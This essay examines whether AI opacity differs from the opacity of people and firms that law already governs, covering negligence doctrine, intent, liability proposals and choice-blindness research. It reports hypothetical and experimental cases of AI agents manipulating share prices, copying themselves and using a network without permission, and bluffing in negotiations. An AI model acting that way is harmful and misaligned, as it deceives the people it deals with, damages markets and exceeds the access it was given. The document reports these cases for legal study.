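# Whether the opacity of AI differs from the opacity of the people and corporations that law already governs

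## The argument that law already governs opaque agents

Legal systems have always governed people whose motives nobody else can observe. A judge in a collision case cannot look into the driver's mind, a medical tribunal cannot watch a surgeon decide, and a court reviewing a merger has only minutes and testimony to show why the directors voted as they did. An agent is opaque in this sense when other people, and sometimes the agent itself, cannot directly observe its real reasons for acting. Courts manage despite this opacity, mostly by judging conduct and its results.

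Many AI systems are opaque too, and some people conclude that governments should regulate what goes on inside them. The most direct way would be a specification of values, a rule stating what an AI developer must train its system to value or refuse. Critics of such proposals reply that law governs drivers, doctors and company boards even though nobody prescribes their inner values, so an opaque model should need no such prescription.

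The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in 2009, in *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was objecting to a workshop where two dozen experts had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson argued that someone choosing a country to live in wants peaceful neighbours with something to trade, and does not choose by surveys of their values. The same person should want robots that are capable and law-abiding, whatever else the robots value. A reader replied under the post that anyone who could build a robot to value obeying the law could presumably give it other values too. In another Overcoming Bias post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson wrote that trade, contract, law and treaties keep the peace among people who differ, but only if the parties are similar enough to use those methods. Much of the dispute about AI is over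 whether AIs and people would be similar enough.

### What a trained model is

The systems at issue are mostly neural networks, which are opaque because of how developers make them. In older software, a programmer wrote the rules by hand. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by links, and each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training begins with weights that do nothing useful. A program runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The model is the finished weights together with the layout of the network.

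The developers choose the data, the layout and the measure of success, but they do not write code that makes the model flatter its users or decline to discuss poisons. Such a tendency is a trained disposition, a behaviour that results from training, and the developers may discover it only by testing the model. Anyone who has the model file can print every weight and still not know why the model rejected a particular loan application. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) point out in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that such systems are often opaque even to their designers.

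AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that an agent's objectives come from several stages of training, the operator's standing instructions, the user's requests and the agent's stored memories, and that no human fully controls or observes the combination.

A company runs a model by loading its weights onto computer chips, and each running copy is called an instance. Thousands of instances can share the same weights while serving different customers and holding different conversations in memory. A customer's complaint that "the AI" gave bad advice could be about the model, one instance, or a group of instances working together.

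### The equal-opacity argument

The best-known philosophical defence of opaque AI comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Their target was a habit of asking more of machines than of people. A House of Lords committee, for instance, had just called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could explain its decisions fully, even if that meant delay. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the defence to three lines, which make up the equal-opacity argument:

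1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are at least as transparent as human ones, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So the demand that opaque AI be more transparent is a mistake.

Most of the evidence for premise 1 is about people. A loan officer relies partly on an impression formed in the first few seconds, which the applicant's clothes can affect. Hostile press coverage sways judges about as much as jurors, despite honest efforts at impartiality. A sentencing judge may state how much weight each statutory factor received, but the brain process that produced those weights remains hidden. Experiments in which people sincerely misreport their own reasons also support the premise. Appeals reveal little more, since higher courts are reluctant to disturb a trial judge's discretion or a finding about which witness to believe.

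Premise 2 depends on what explanations are for. Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires rather than by mechanism. If somebody asks why Mary stayed in on Saturday night, the useful answer is that she is saving for a house, not a map of her neurons. A comparable explanation for a machine would list the factors that counted most, or state what would have changed the result. For example, an insurer's program might report that a driver would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

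The double standard seems real. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) report three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. They add that judges, recruiters and physicians have no obligation to explain how they decide, but this needs qualifying for judges. Courts commonly have to give legal reasons for a judgment, though they need not explain the psychology behind it.

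The equal-opacity argument supports weaker conclusions about law than people often draw from it. Zerilli and colleagues treat the power to review decisions as part of the rule of law and support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they dispute what form the explanation should take. They want standards to rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides. They even allow stricter rules for machines that could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They do not argue that liability for harm makes rules about a system's values unnecessary. That conclusion needs two more premises, and one can accept the whole equal-opacity argument while rejecting either. The first is that courts and regulators govern opaque people and firms well enough without prescribing their values. The second is that whatever makes this possible is also present with AI.

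Günther and Kasirzadeh resist the argument because engineers design algorithms and can change them, while nobody can easily rewire a human brain. They argue that engineers therefore bear more responsibility for the results and should meet a higher standard. Their example is the Lion Air crash of a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people after the plane's software relied heavily on a single faulty sensor and pushed the nose down. It may be correct to say that the software "believed" the plane was climbing, but an engineer who wants to prevent the next crash has to know about the sensor. The point about control applies better to neural networks than the example does, since a network may have no single part to blame. Developers can shape a model's dispositions in a way that no legislature can shape the character of drivers. This is the best reason for thinking that a specification of values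 might be sensible for AI even though it would be absurd for people.

### What "opaque" can mean

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what "opaque" means, and the word covers at least five complaints. The simplest is secrecy, as when a vendor refuses to disclose its scoring formula. Courts can remedy that by ordering disclosure. Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) separate the other four in *The black box problem revisited*, and they think people treat these four as one "black box" problem.

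Brożek and colleagues use "the opacity problem" to mean complexity, where nobody can follow the steps from input to output. They imagine a program that recommends sentences for repeat offenders after searching a database too large for anyone to read in a lifetime. Its designers know how it searches for patterns, but not which pattern led to a given sentence. Brożek and colleagues dismiss the problem because psychologists have only a tentative outline of how a judge's mind works, which they think makes the mind more opaque than the program. The comparison is fair but settles less than they suppose. The prisoner wants to know which pattern led to his longer sentence, and a description of the search procedure does not tell him. On that question, the judge and the program look about equally opaque. This is enough for premise 1, but it does not make the program more transparent than the judge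 in any way that matters to the prisoner.

A different complaint is that AI is strange. People automatically ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions to one another, so another person's decision seems intelligible even when its causes are hidden. They find it hard to do the same for an algorithm once they know it is one. Brożek and colleagues expect this unease to last, unlike the early fear of electricity or cars, because AI systems appear to do something that people attribute only to creatures with minds.

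AI systems can also be unpredictable. People dislike unexpected results, but developers build these systems partly to find what people have missed. Unpredictability matters in court because negligence usually covers only harm that the defendant could have foreseen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, anticipates that developers will claim the path to an injury was too novel or obscure for anyone to foresee, and argues that this defense misallocates responsibility.

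The last complaint is that an AI system cannot justify its decisions, because only the reasoning that led to a decision can justify it and nobody can trace the system's reasoning. Brożek and colleagues reply that human judges often reach a result first and find the reasons afterwards, and that a sound justification should count even if it comes after the decision. They sketch a system in which one part proposes a decision from patterns in past cases and another looks for legal grounds for it and can veto the decision if it finds none. The veto would stop decisions that no legal argument supports, but it would miss those made on bad grounds for which a plausible legal argument can still be found. Written judgments can hide bad grounds in the same way, and lawyers have tools for that problem that do not depend on anyone's stated reasons.

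### Liability, incentives and outcome review

If a delivery driver for a large company speeds on a wet road and hits a cyclist, a court can hold her liable for negligence, which is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. She must then pay for the harm. Lawyers call this an objective standard because it compares her conduct with a reasonable person's, whatever she was thinking. Her employer will probably have to pay too, even if it trained her well, under vicarious liability, which makes a person or firm liable for the acts of someone acting on its behalf. If the crash happened instead because the van left the factory with a flawed brake, the manufacturer may owe damages however careful its inspections were, under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault.

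Incentives influence an agent before it causes harm. If an insurer raises a delivery company's premium after every accident, the company has a reason to slow its drivers down, and nobody has to tell it how. Outcome review means judging an agent by the results or pattern of its decisions without first establishing its motives. A regulator might go through a year of records, find that the company's vans hit cyclists twice as often as its rivals' do, and act on that figure alone. Zerilli and colleagues propose a similar method for high-stakes decisions, called performance-based auditing, which periodically checks whether a person or machine does the work properly.

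A rule that specified values would require the company to make its drivers care more about cyclists than about punctuality. Such a rule would be intrusive for human drivers, and no inspector could tell whether the company had complied. A comparable rule for AI might require a developer to train its model to refuse to help with poisonings. A liability rule would let the developer decide how to train the model and hold the developer liable when somebody is poisoned with the model's help.

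*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) gives the fullest legal statement of this argument. Courts have long dealt with people whose minds they cannot read, and with corporations that have no single intention. Sometimes they ascribe an intention, treating a person who acts knowing that injury is practically certain as having intended it. Otherwise they apply an objective standard. Ayres and Balkin would extend both methods to AI. For legal wrongs that require mens rea, a state of mind such as intent or knowledge, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the AI program behaved reasonably. Those who use AI would be responsible for it as principals, the persons or companies on whose behalf an agent acts. They would also be responsible for careless training or supervision, and for hosting a program that foreseeably harms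 people.

They think AI is the easier case in one respect. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, because a lower bar would deter valuable speech. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone has no freedom of speech to protect, so a court can stop asking about states of mind and treat the chatbot as a badly designed product. None of this requires an AI system to become a legal person. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also argue that rules of attribution can achieve the practical results that others expect from AI personhood.

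The contrast with specifying values is less clear in practice than in the van example. Ayres and Balkin would have developers choose training data with care, filter harmful output and test for known risks. A court that decides whether a developer did enough of this may end up deciding which refusals the developer should have trained into the model. The remaining difference is mostly one of timing and detail, since the court acts after an injury and leaves the choice of means to the developer. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) take a middle position, that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. This prescribes only one disposition. It would also supply the law-abiding robots that Hanson took for granted.

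### Where the comparison might fail

The argument that law already governs opaque agents assumes that AI systems do not differ from people or firms in any important way. One possible difference is that AI systems are strange, not just unfamiliar. Hill holds that the hidden processes in human minds are stable and alike, while those in AI systems are not.

AI models can also be copied. A driver's bad habit stays with one driver, but all instances of a model share the same weights and can influence one another, so many may fail together (correlated failure). Copying also makes it hard to count the defendants. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a household's internet connection and brings in other companies' agents, until the household is using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the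 agents no longer exist. A corporation must register a new subsidiary, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, but an AI agent can create other agents without registering them. Developers often replace their models, so a good record may belong to a system that is no longer running.

There may also be no one to sanction. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could question, prosecute and replace. AI agents can act with no identifiable human in that role. She tests five liability doctrines and finds that each fails where nobody can identify a developer or deployer. Zerilli and colleagues answered an earlier form of this worry by arguing that people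 need penalties because their motives can lead them astray, and that a machine without such motives needs none. But they were writing about tools that score parole and loan applications, not the agents Arbel and colleagues discuss, which on their account pursue goals different from those of their makers and users.

Even when there is a company to fine, the fine influences an AI model's behavior less directly than an employee's. An employer can warn or dismiss a careless driver, while a developer has to retrain the model or restrict its use, and the retraining has to work. Some defendants will also escape the penalty. A firm without assets is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so it has less reason to fear them. An open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, can run in an altered copy on a stranger's computer, and the victim may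 never learn whose.

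## Vaughan v. Menlove: judging conduct without reading minds

English judges gave the objective standard its classic form in a case about a haystack. In the summer of 1835 a farmer named Menlove had a haystack near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages that Vaughan owned and let to tenants. Badly stacked hay heats up as it ferments and can catch fire by itself. Over five weeks people repeatedly warned Menlove that his haystack was dangerous. His stock was insured, and when someone advised him to take the haystack down he replied that "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through the hay, but it caught fire anyway, and the chimney may have caused the fire. The flames spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed both cottages.

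*Vaughan v. Menlove* came before the Court of Common Pleas in January 1837, after a jury had found for Vaughan. The trial judge, Patteson, had told the jurors to decide whether Menlove had been grossly negligent, judging him by the caution of a prudent man. Menlove's side wanted a new trial on whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they argued, he should not be liable for the misfortune of lacking the highest intelligence. They added that he had made no contract promising Vaughan any particular level of care, and that prudence varies so much with people's abilities that "ordinary prudence" gives a jury nothing definite to apply. His lawyer could also quote Patteson, who had said in an earlier case about bills of exchange that he never could understand what was meant by circumstances that ought to make a prudent man suspicious.

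Chief Justice Tindal thought Menlove's own test was the uncertain one, because a rule that required only each defendant's best judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". Juries had long managed to apply the prudent-man standard to people who looked after other people's goods. For example, someone who borrowed a horse owed nothing if thieves took it from his stable, unless he or his servant had left the door open. The other judges agreed, and Justice Park added that the only reason to alter the verdict would be to increase the damages.

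Tindal's stated reason for the rule was that people's judgment varies, not that it is hidden. The rule deals with both problems, because a jury can compare Menlove with a prudent farmer without measuring his intelligence or knowing his thoughts. The drawback is that a slow-witted man who did his honest best must pay damages just as a careless man would.

### Holmes and Hand on how much care is enough

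The American jurist Holmes (1881), in Lecture III of *The Common Law*, asked what justifies making people pay in such cases. Someone who breaks a contract has agreed to bear the loss, but someone who injures a neighbour has agreed to nothing, so the justification must lie in the conduct that everyone may fairly expect of everyone else. Holmes noticed that the law of torts (civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass) is full of moral words like "malice" and "fraud", which make liability look like a response to a bad state of mind. The English legal philosopher John Austin concluded that it was, and regarded damages as a penalty for disobedience and negligence as a condition of the wrongdoer's mind.

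Other lawyers held that people act at their peril and must pay for any harm their voluntary acts cause. On this view, a man who lifts a stick in self-defence and accidentally hits someone behind him is liable however careful he was. Holmes objected that this principle has no natural limit and would extend to even the remotest consequences of an act. It would also make a railway pay for every injury its workers caused on the job, so courts would have had no reason to investigate the railway's negligence. An external standard of care avoids both extremes. Menlove must pay for taking less care than his neighbours could expect, whatever was in his mind. But a farmer who burns weeds carefully owes nothing if a sudden storm spreads the fire, as an older case cited in *Vaughan v. Menlove* recognised.

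An external standard still leaves open how much care is enough. The American judge Learned Hand gave an answer in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. A defendant who leaves out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Vaughan's lawyers valued his cottages at £500; the other figures here are invented. Suppose the rick had a 1 in 20 chance of burning the cottages down and taking it apart would have cost £5 in labour. The expected loss was then 0.05 × £500 = £25, so Menlove was negligent to leave the rick standing. If the chance had been 1 in 200, the expected loss would have been £2.50 and he could reasonably have left it alone. A partial precaution is worth the expected loss it removes. If the chimney had cut the chance of fire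 from 5% to 3%, it would have been worth up to £10. The remaining 3% would still have meant an expected loss of £15, so Menlove should have spent the £5 as well.

In this calculation, L includes the loss of Vaughan's cottages, so Menlove's insurance does not reduce it. P is the probability of fire that a prudent person would have recognised, whatever Menlove's own estimate was. Tindal thought it well known that carelessly stacked hay catches fire. For an AI agent, P is usually the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, because people have little experience of what such agents do.

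### Wrongs that require a state of mind

Much of the law depends on what a defendant was thinking. Theft, fraud and murder all require mens rea, or a guilty mind. Someone who takes another person's coat by mistake is not a thief, even if his actions look just like a thief's. The heaviest penalties are usually for harm caused on purpose, and the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

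Courts usually infer these states of mind. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man collected spent bomb casings from an air force range and said he thought they were abandoned. The US Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove criminal intent and that the jury should decide the question from all the circumstances. The trial judge had been wrong to presume intent from the taking alone. Gervais and Nay point to other evidence of purpose, such as repeating an act or changing method to get around an obstacle. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts may also treat a defendant who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it. The verdict in *Vaughan v. Menlove* did not depend on motive, but Justice Vaughan, who shared the plaintiff's surname, still concluded from the remark about chancing it that Menlove had been thinking of his insurance.

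Prosecutors have used the same kind of evidence when software carried out the act. Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) describes the conviction of Michael Coscia for "spoofing", placing large orders that the trader plans to cancel, in order to move the price. Coscia's program placed and withdrew such orders within milliseconds. The evidence included an abnormally high ratio of orders to completed trades and the testimony of the programmer, whom Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The program's instructions and the programmer's testimony revealed Coscia's intent, even though the program had no intentions of its own.

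### Risky agents and the people who deploy them

In the hayrick case, an AI agent could be compared to Menlove, whose conduct the court judged, or to his hay, a dangerous thing that he failed to manage. Ayres and Balkin use both comparisons. They would have courts presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, but the people or companies behind it would remain liable. A firm should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with software. If it uses AI to do the work of a fiduciary, someone legally bound to put a client's interests first, it should owe the client the highest standard of care.

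Ayres and Balkin draw on *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, to argue that a chatbot has no freedom of speech to protect. The US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the defendant had some understanding that his messages were threatening, so that fear of prosecution would not silence lawful speakers. Ayres and Balkin add that a program does not censor itself out of such fear. They also consider the interests of people who want a program's output, and point out that courts do not excuse a malicious libel because readers wanted to read it.

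This answer leaves out the developer, which can be deterred even if its program cannot. A company that fears defamation claims may train its chatbot to refuse every question about politicians' misconduct, so users lose accurate answers along with false ones. A reasonableness standard does not require the company to prevent every error, which limits this effect but does not remove it.

Responsibility would also have to be divided, since one company may train a model, another adjust it for a particular purpose and a third offer it to the public. Ayres and Balkin would fit each company's duty to its role, and they expect users to take care too. Anyone who asks a language model for a list of a person's crimes should know that it may invent some, and should check the list before publishing it. If models become reliable enough, skipping the check may be reasonable, because the probability of harm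 (P in Hand's formula) will have fallen. If a user sets out to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, the ordinary inquiry into intent still works, and Ayres and Balkin would treat that purpose as malice.

A reasonableness test can lose distinctions that depend on intent. American copyright law, for example, allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement. Ayres and Balkin say a language model cannot infringe willfully, and they would apply the reasonableness test here too. The test would identify a careless company, but carelessness alone does not justify the higher sum that the statute reserves for deliberate infringers. Courts would still need evidence about the people involved, which is sometimes missing.

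### When the evidence of intent runs out

Bathaee argues that opaque AI can defeat legal tests of intent altogether. Lawyers can cross-examine people and read their emails and memos, and experts can read the instructions in a conventional program. A neural network may offer neither kind of evidence. Bathaee distinguishes "weak" black boxes, where an investigator can probe the system to rank its inputs roughly by importance, from "strong" ones, where even a rough ranking is impossible.

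His main example is an AI program that learns to trade shares using prices, news and a Twitter account. Its designer gives it the single goal of making a profit. The program starts placing orders and quickly withdrawing some of them, and retweeting news articles around the time of its trades. One share's price crashes within seconds and the program makes money. Investors sue for manipulation and for false statements in the retweets. The designer answers, truthfully, that he never told the program to mislead anyone and was surprised that it retweeted at all. Some American rules on manipulation apply only if the defendant acted in order to move the price. The designer was at most careless in not restricting the program, so he may escape liability for conduct that would be fraudulent if a human trader did it deliberately.

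Other legal tests concern a person's grounds for a decision. Bathaee imagines a bank that uses AI to value houses and sells securities backed by their mortgages. A valuation is an opinion, and under American securities law, an investor who sues over a mistaken opinion must generally show that the bank did not believe it or left out important facts about its basis. The bank can honestly say that it trusted its system. An investor who suspects that the system gave too little weight to floor area cannot prove it, even if a ranking of the inputs shows that the number of bathrooms counted for more.

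Bathaee sees a similar problem with causation, because courts often ask whether the injury was a foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct. If nobody could foresee the AI's solution, the connection between its designer and the injury looks weak. He rejects strict liability as a remedy because, he argues, people cannot take precautions against effects they cannot foresee. He proposes a sliding scale instead. Courts would largely keep the present tests where a person makes the decision with AI assistance. Where the AI acts by itself, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what limits its creators or users had set and how closely they had watched it.

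His argument is strong against existing laws that require purpose. It is weaker against Ayres and Balkin, who propose to replace many of those requirements, and weaker still against ordinary negligence. Menlove could not have known when his rick would ignite or where in the hay the fire would start. He only had to foresee the kind of harm, which is generally all that courts require in negligence cases. The designer of the trading program may have been unable to predict its retweets, but he had given a profit-seeking program a way to send messages to the market with no restriction on their content. A careful designer could have foreseen some form of manipulation. Strict liability could still influence a designer who cannot predict a particular strategy, because he can test the system for longer, limit the accounts it can reach, buy insurance or keep it off the market.

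### Two replies from existing law

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks legal scholars exaggerate how unusual AI is. He approaches liability through economics and concludes that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products. On causation, he compares them to medical treatment. Courts have found ways to decide cases in which a doctor made a mistake but the patient might not have recovered anyway. Some American courts compensate the patient for the lost chance. If a missed diagnosis cuts the chance of survival from 40% to 25%, the award might be 15% of the full damages. A court could do something similar when an AI diagnostic system makes the mistake and nobody can tell whether a better one would have saved the patient.

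He also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American product law imposes strict liability for such defects, whereas liability for a poor design usually depends on weighing risks against benefits. Under his proposal, an injured person could win without showing that the developer should have foreseen the model's behaviour. It would be difficult to decide when data are inadequate rather than merely imperfect, since every model learns from incomplete data.

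Herbosch accepts that the law needs adjusting for very complex systems and for systems whose benefits go largely to people other than their developers and users. In the second case, a developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may deploy too little. His analysis covers only AI that performs specific tasks, so it gives less support for conclusions about agents with broad instructions. His medical comparison helps with causation but not with the laws on fraud and manipulation that worry Bathaee most.

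Gervais and Nay address intent directly. They argue that legal intent has always been a tool for assigning responsibility, so courts can treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose without deciding whether the AI has a mind. They propose five factors:

1. Autonomy and initiative: how far the system chose its own methods, beyond what people told it to do.
2. Goal persistence: whether it kept pursuing an objective when it met obstacles.
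3. Inducement of reliance: whether its makers designed it to win trust or emotional attachment.
4. Opacity: whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
5. Deployment context: whether it operated in a high-risk field such as finance or health care, or dealt with children or other vulnerable people.

Only the first two factors are evidence of purpose in the ordinary sense. The other three are mainly reasons to hold somebody responsible for the harm. Opacity protects the defendant on Bathaee's account, but it counts against the defendant under Gervais and Nay's factors. A court could draw an adverse inference when a company controls a system and cannot explain what the system did. Gervais and Nay accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial. They don't weight the factors, so two courts could reach opposite results on the same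 facts.

They support the first two factors with two experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a small web server while the test environment produced missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. Across fifty trials, the agent changed its methods but never substituted an easier goal, even when it gave up. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence in a hundred sessions. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints, although nobody had told them to bluff. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering, so independent replication would be valuable. Sticking to an assigned programming task is also poor evidence of an intention to harm anyone.

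The bluffing is more useful as evidence of what deployers of such agents should expect. Recklessness under the Model Penal Code requires conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay argue that as evidence of deception accumulates, deployers will find it harder to claim that it surprised them. A company that refuses to test its system may be guilty of willful blindness. Negligence would then mostly cover risks that nobody had yet documented, as in a new industry. But general knowledge that agents sometimes deceive cannot be enough by itself, or using one to negotiate any contract would be reckless. Gervais and Nay agree that not every deployment is reckless. A court would have to consider the particular risk and the safeguards against it, much as it does under Hand's formula.

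This reply only partly works for Bathaee's trading program. The designer might now be reckless, but recklessness is not enough under a law that requires the purpose of moving the price. Gervais and Nay suggest new offences of endangerment that would punish people for deploying dangerous systems without proof that anyone intended the harm. Legislators would have to write these offences, and a badly drafted one could also discourage useful systems.

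### Inference without a shared mind

Justice Vaughan could guess that Menlove was thinking about his insurance because he knew what insured people tend to think about. Bathaee notes that many rules of evidence contain similar assumptions about how people think. American courts may let a jury treat a defendant's intimidation of a witness as a sign that he knows he is guilty. A similar inference about an AI agent is less secure, because an agent that deletes its activity log may be hiding something or may have been rewarded in training for freeing disk space. Bathaee compares understanding such a system to understanding another highly intelligent species with different senses.

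Gervais and Nay would reply that courts need only a pattern of conduct, which is plausible if the aim is to predict behavior. People learned by watching hay that damp hay burns, and enough experience with AI agents could show when they are likely to make false statements. But a charge of fraud depends on the purpose of deceiving, which a reliable prediction of false statements does not establish. Judges could eventually infer an AI's purpose from a record of how similar agents have behaved, if that is mainly how they infer purpose in people. A longer record may not be enough if judges instead imagine what they would have wanted in the defendant's position, as Hill's claim that human minds are alike would suggest.

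## The choice blindness experiments: people who misreport their own reasons

A court cannot observe a person's motive, but it can ask them about it. They may lie, and cross-examination exists partly to expose lies. Psychologists have suggested that honest people may also be wrong about why they acted. They call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a reason that did not cause what they did. Some of the best-known evidence for confabulation comes from experiments that used a card trick.

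*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. Each participant saw fifteen pairs, and after six of the choices had to pick up the chosen photograph and explain why they had preferred it. In three of those six trials, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph, showing the other face. He laid the photographs face down and slid the card hidden behind the chosen one across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant then picked up the face they had rejected and had to explain why they preferred it.

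Participants objected at once in 46 of the 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned only in an interview at the end, they detected no more than 26%. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. Those with unlimited time caught more swaps on the spot, but still no more than 27%, even when the faces were dissimilar.

Some explanations could not have been true. For instance, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations still fitted the original choice, as when a participant praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph he was now holding. Three raters, who did not know which trials involved a swap, scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. On average, explanations of swapped choices scored the same as explanations of real ones.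 A judge listening to the participants would have had little chance of telling the two apart.

In the experiment, people explained a choice they had not made. Because their explanations sounded so ordinary, the result casts some doubt on ordinary explanations too. It does not show why anyone preferred the face they originally chose. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, on which confabulation is normal and the truthfulness of a report has to be argued for, but they don't commit to it or draw any conclusion about the mechanism.

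### Nisbett and Wilson on guessing one's own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had already proposed a mechanism in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When people explain a choice, they rely on a general theory of what causes such choices and name the most plausible cause. Their explanation will be right if the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and wrong if it was neither. A driver who brakes for a child will explain herself correctly because a child in the road is an obvious reason to brake, but on this view her explanation is still a good guess.

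In Nisbett and Wilson's most famous example, as Wu (2026) recounts it in *Aligning to Illusions*, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and they instead described differences between the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an experiment in which people who feared snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock and stayed steady when a snake appeared. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but when asked directly they did not report being less afraid.

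Critics have disputed both the evidence and the conclusion. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective, and argues that their own data could reflect participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking experiment are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal. People can know part of why they made a choice. A shopper may know that the right-hand pair looked better to her without knowing that its position made it look better. Similarly, the loan officer swayed by an applicant's clothes may report, honestly and correctly, that the applicant seemed unreliable, but this leaves out the influence of the clothes, which is what the applicant is complaining about.

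### Noticing a swap without reporting it

In the card trick, Johansson and colleagues counted a swap as detected only if the participant mentioned it, so they may have missed people who noticed something odd but kept quiet. Psychologists at the University of Tübingen tested this possibility with 64 participants in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). They ran the task on a computer, so participants could report a swap without accusing an experimenter of cheating, and measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise.

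In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer showed each of them the wrong one eight times. They reported 185 of the 328 swaps (56%) at the time. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick, handed out a sheet with all the pairs and asked participants to mark the swapped ones. Participants marked 115 of 138 swaps they had not reported, and they rarely marked unswapped pairs. Ten people had reported no swaps during the experiment, yet on average they marked 6.7 of their eight. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Many of those who reported only some swaps had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key.

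Participants' pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when they did not report the swap. This fits the idea that they noticed, but the measurement is coarse. Swapped trials could be told from ordinary ones by pupil size about 65% of the time, and reported swaps could not be told from unreported ones.

The second experiment, like most earlier studies, used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, and its evidence is weaker. The 23 participants reported 60% of the swaps at once, but afterwards picked out only 20 of the 68 they had not reported. This could reflect forgetting as well as blindness, because strangers' faces are hard to remember. Participants later picked out only 53% of the swaps they had reported. If they remembered the swaps they noticed but did not report about as well, they had noticed roughly half of the unreported swaps.

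*Restoring sight in choice blindness* combines the two experiments and estimates that participants had noticed 65.5% of the unreported swaps. That figure depends heavily on the colour photographs, and people who have just learned about a trick may persuade themselves that they noticed it. The computer task also differed from the card trick because participants saw eight swaps instead of three and became more likely to speak up as they went on. Only 10 of 41 people spoke up at the first swap of a colour photograph, though 31 marked it later.

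Wu's experiment gives mixed evidence of choice blindness. Fifty people compared pairs of AI-written answers online, and four times each, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They caught 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the substitute as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet. But 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine who had caught none of their swaps could describe the trick afterwards.

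So the 13% figure measures how often people objected, not how often they noticed. Some people probably do fail to notice, especially when the faces are unfamiliar and their preferences are weak. The Tübingen results do less to weaken the doubt about people's explanations. Eight of the ten silent participants said that they had made up reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen. This shows how easily people produce a plausible reason on request, though it was not sincere confabulation. The results also don't undermine Nisbett and Wilson's main claim, since someone can remember which stockings she chose and still be wrong about why.

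None of these choices mattered much to the people making them. Earlier studies reviewed in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* found that people noticed almost every altered answer about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. A surgeon who decides to operate will very likely remember the decision, but it is unclear how well she knows what led to it.

### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

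If people know so little about their own reasons, it is odd that other people's decisions seem intelligible to them. *The Human Black-Box*, by Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, reports three experiments on this, each with about 400 people. Some participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how a judge assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending, a recruiter assesses a video interview, or a radiologist reads a scan. Others rated how well they understood an algorithm doing the same job. Half of the participants had to explain the process in detail, in writing, before giving their rating.

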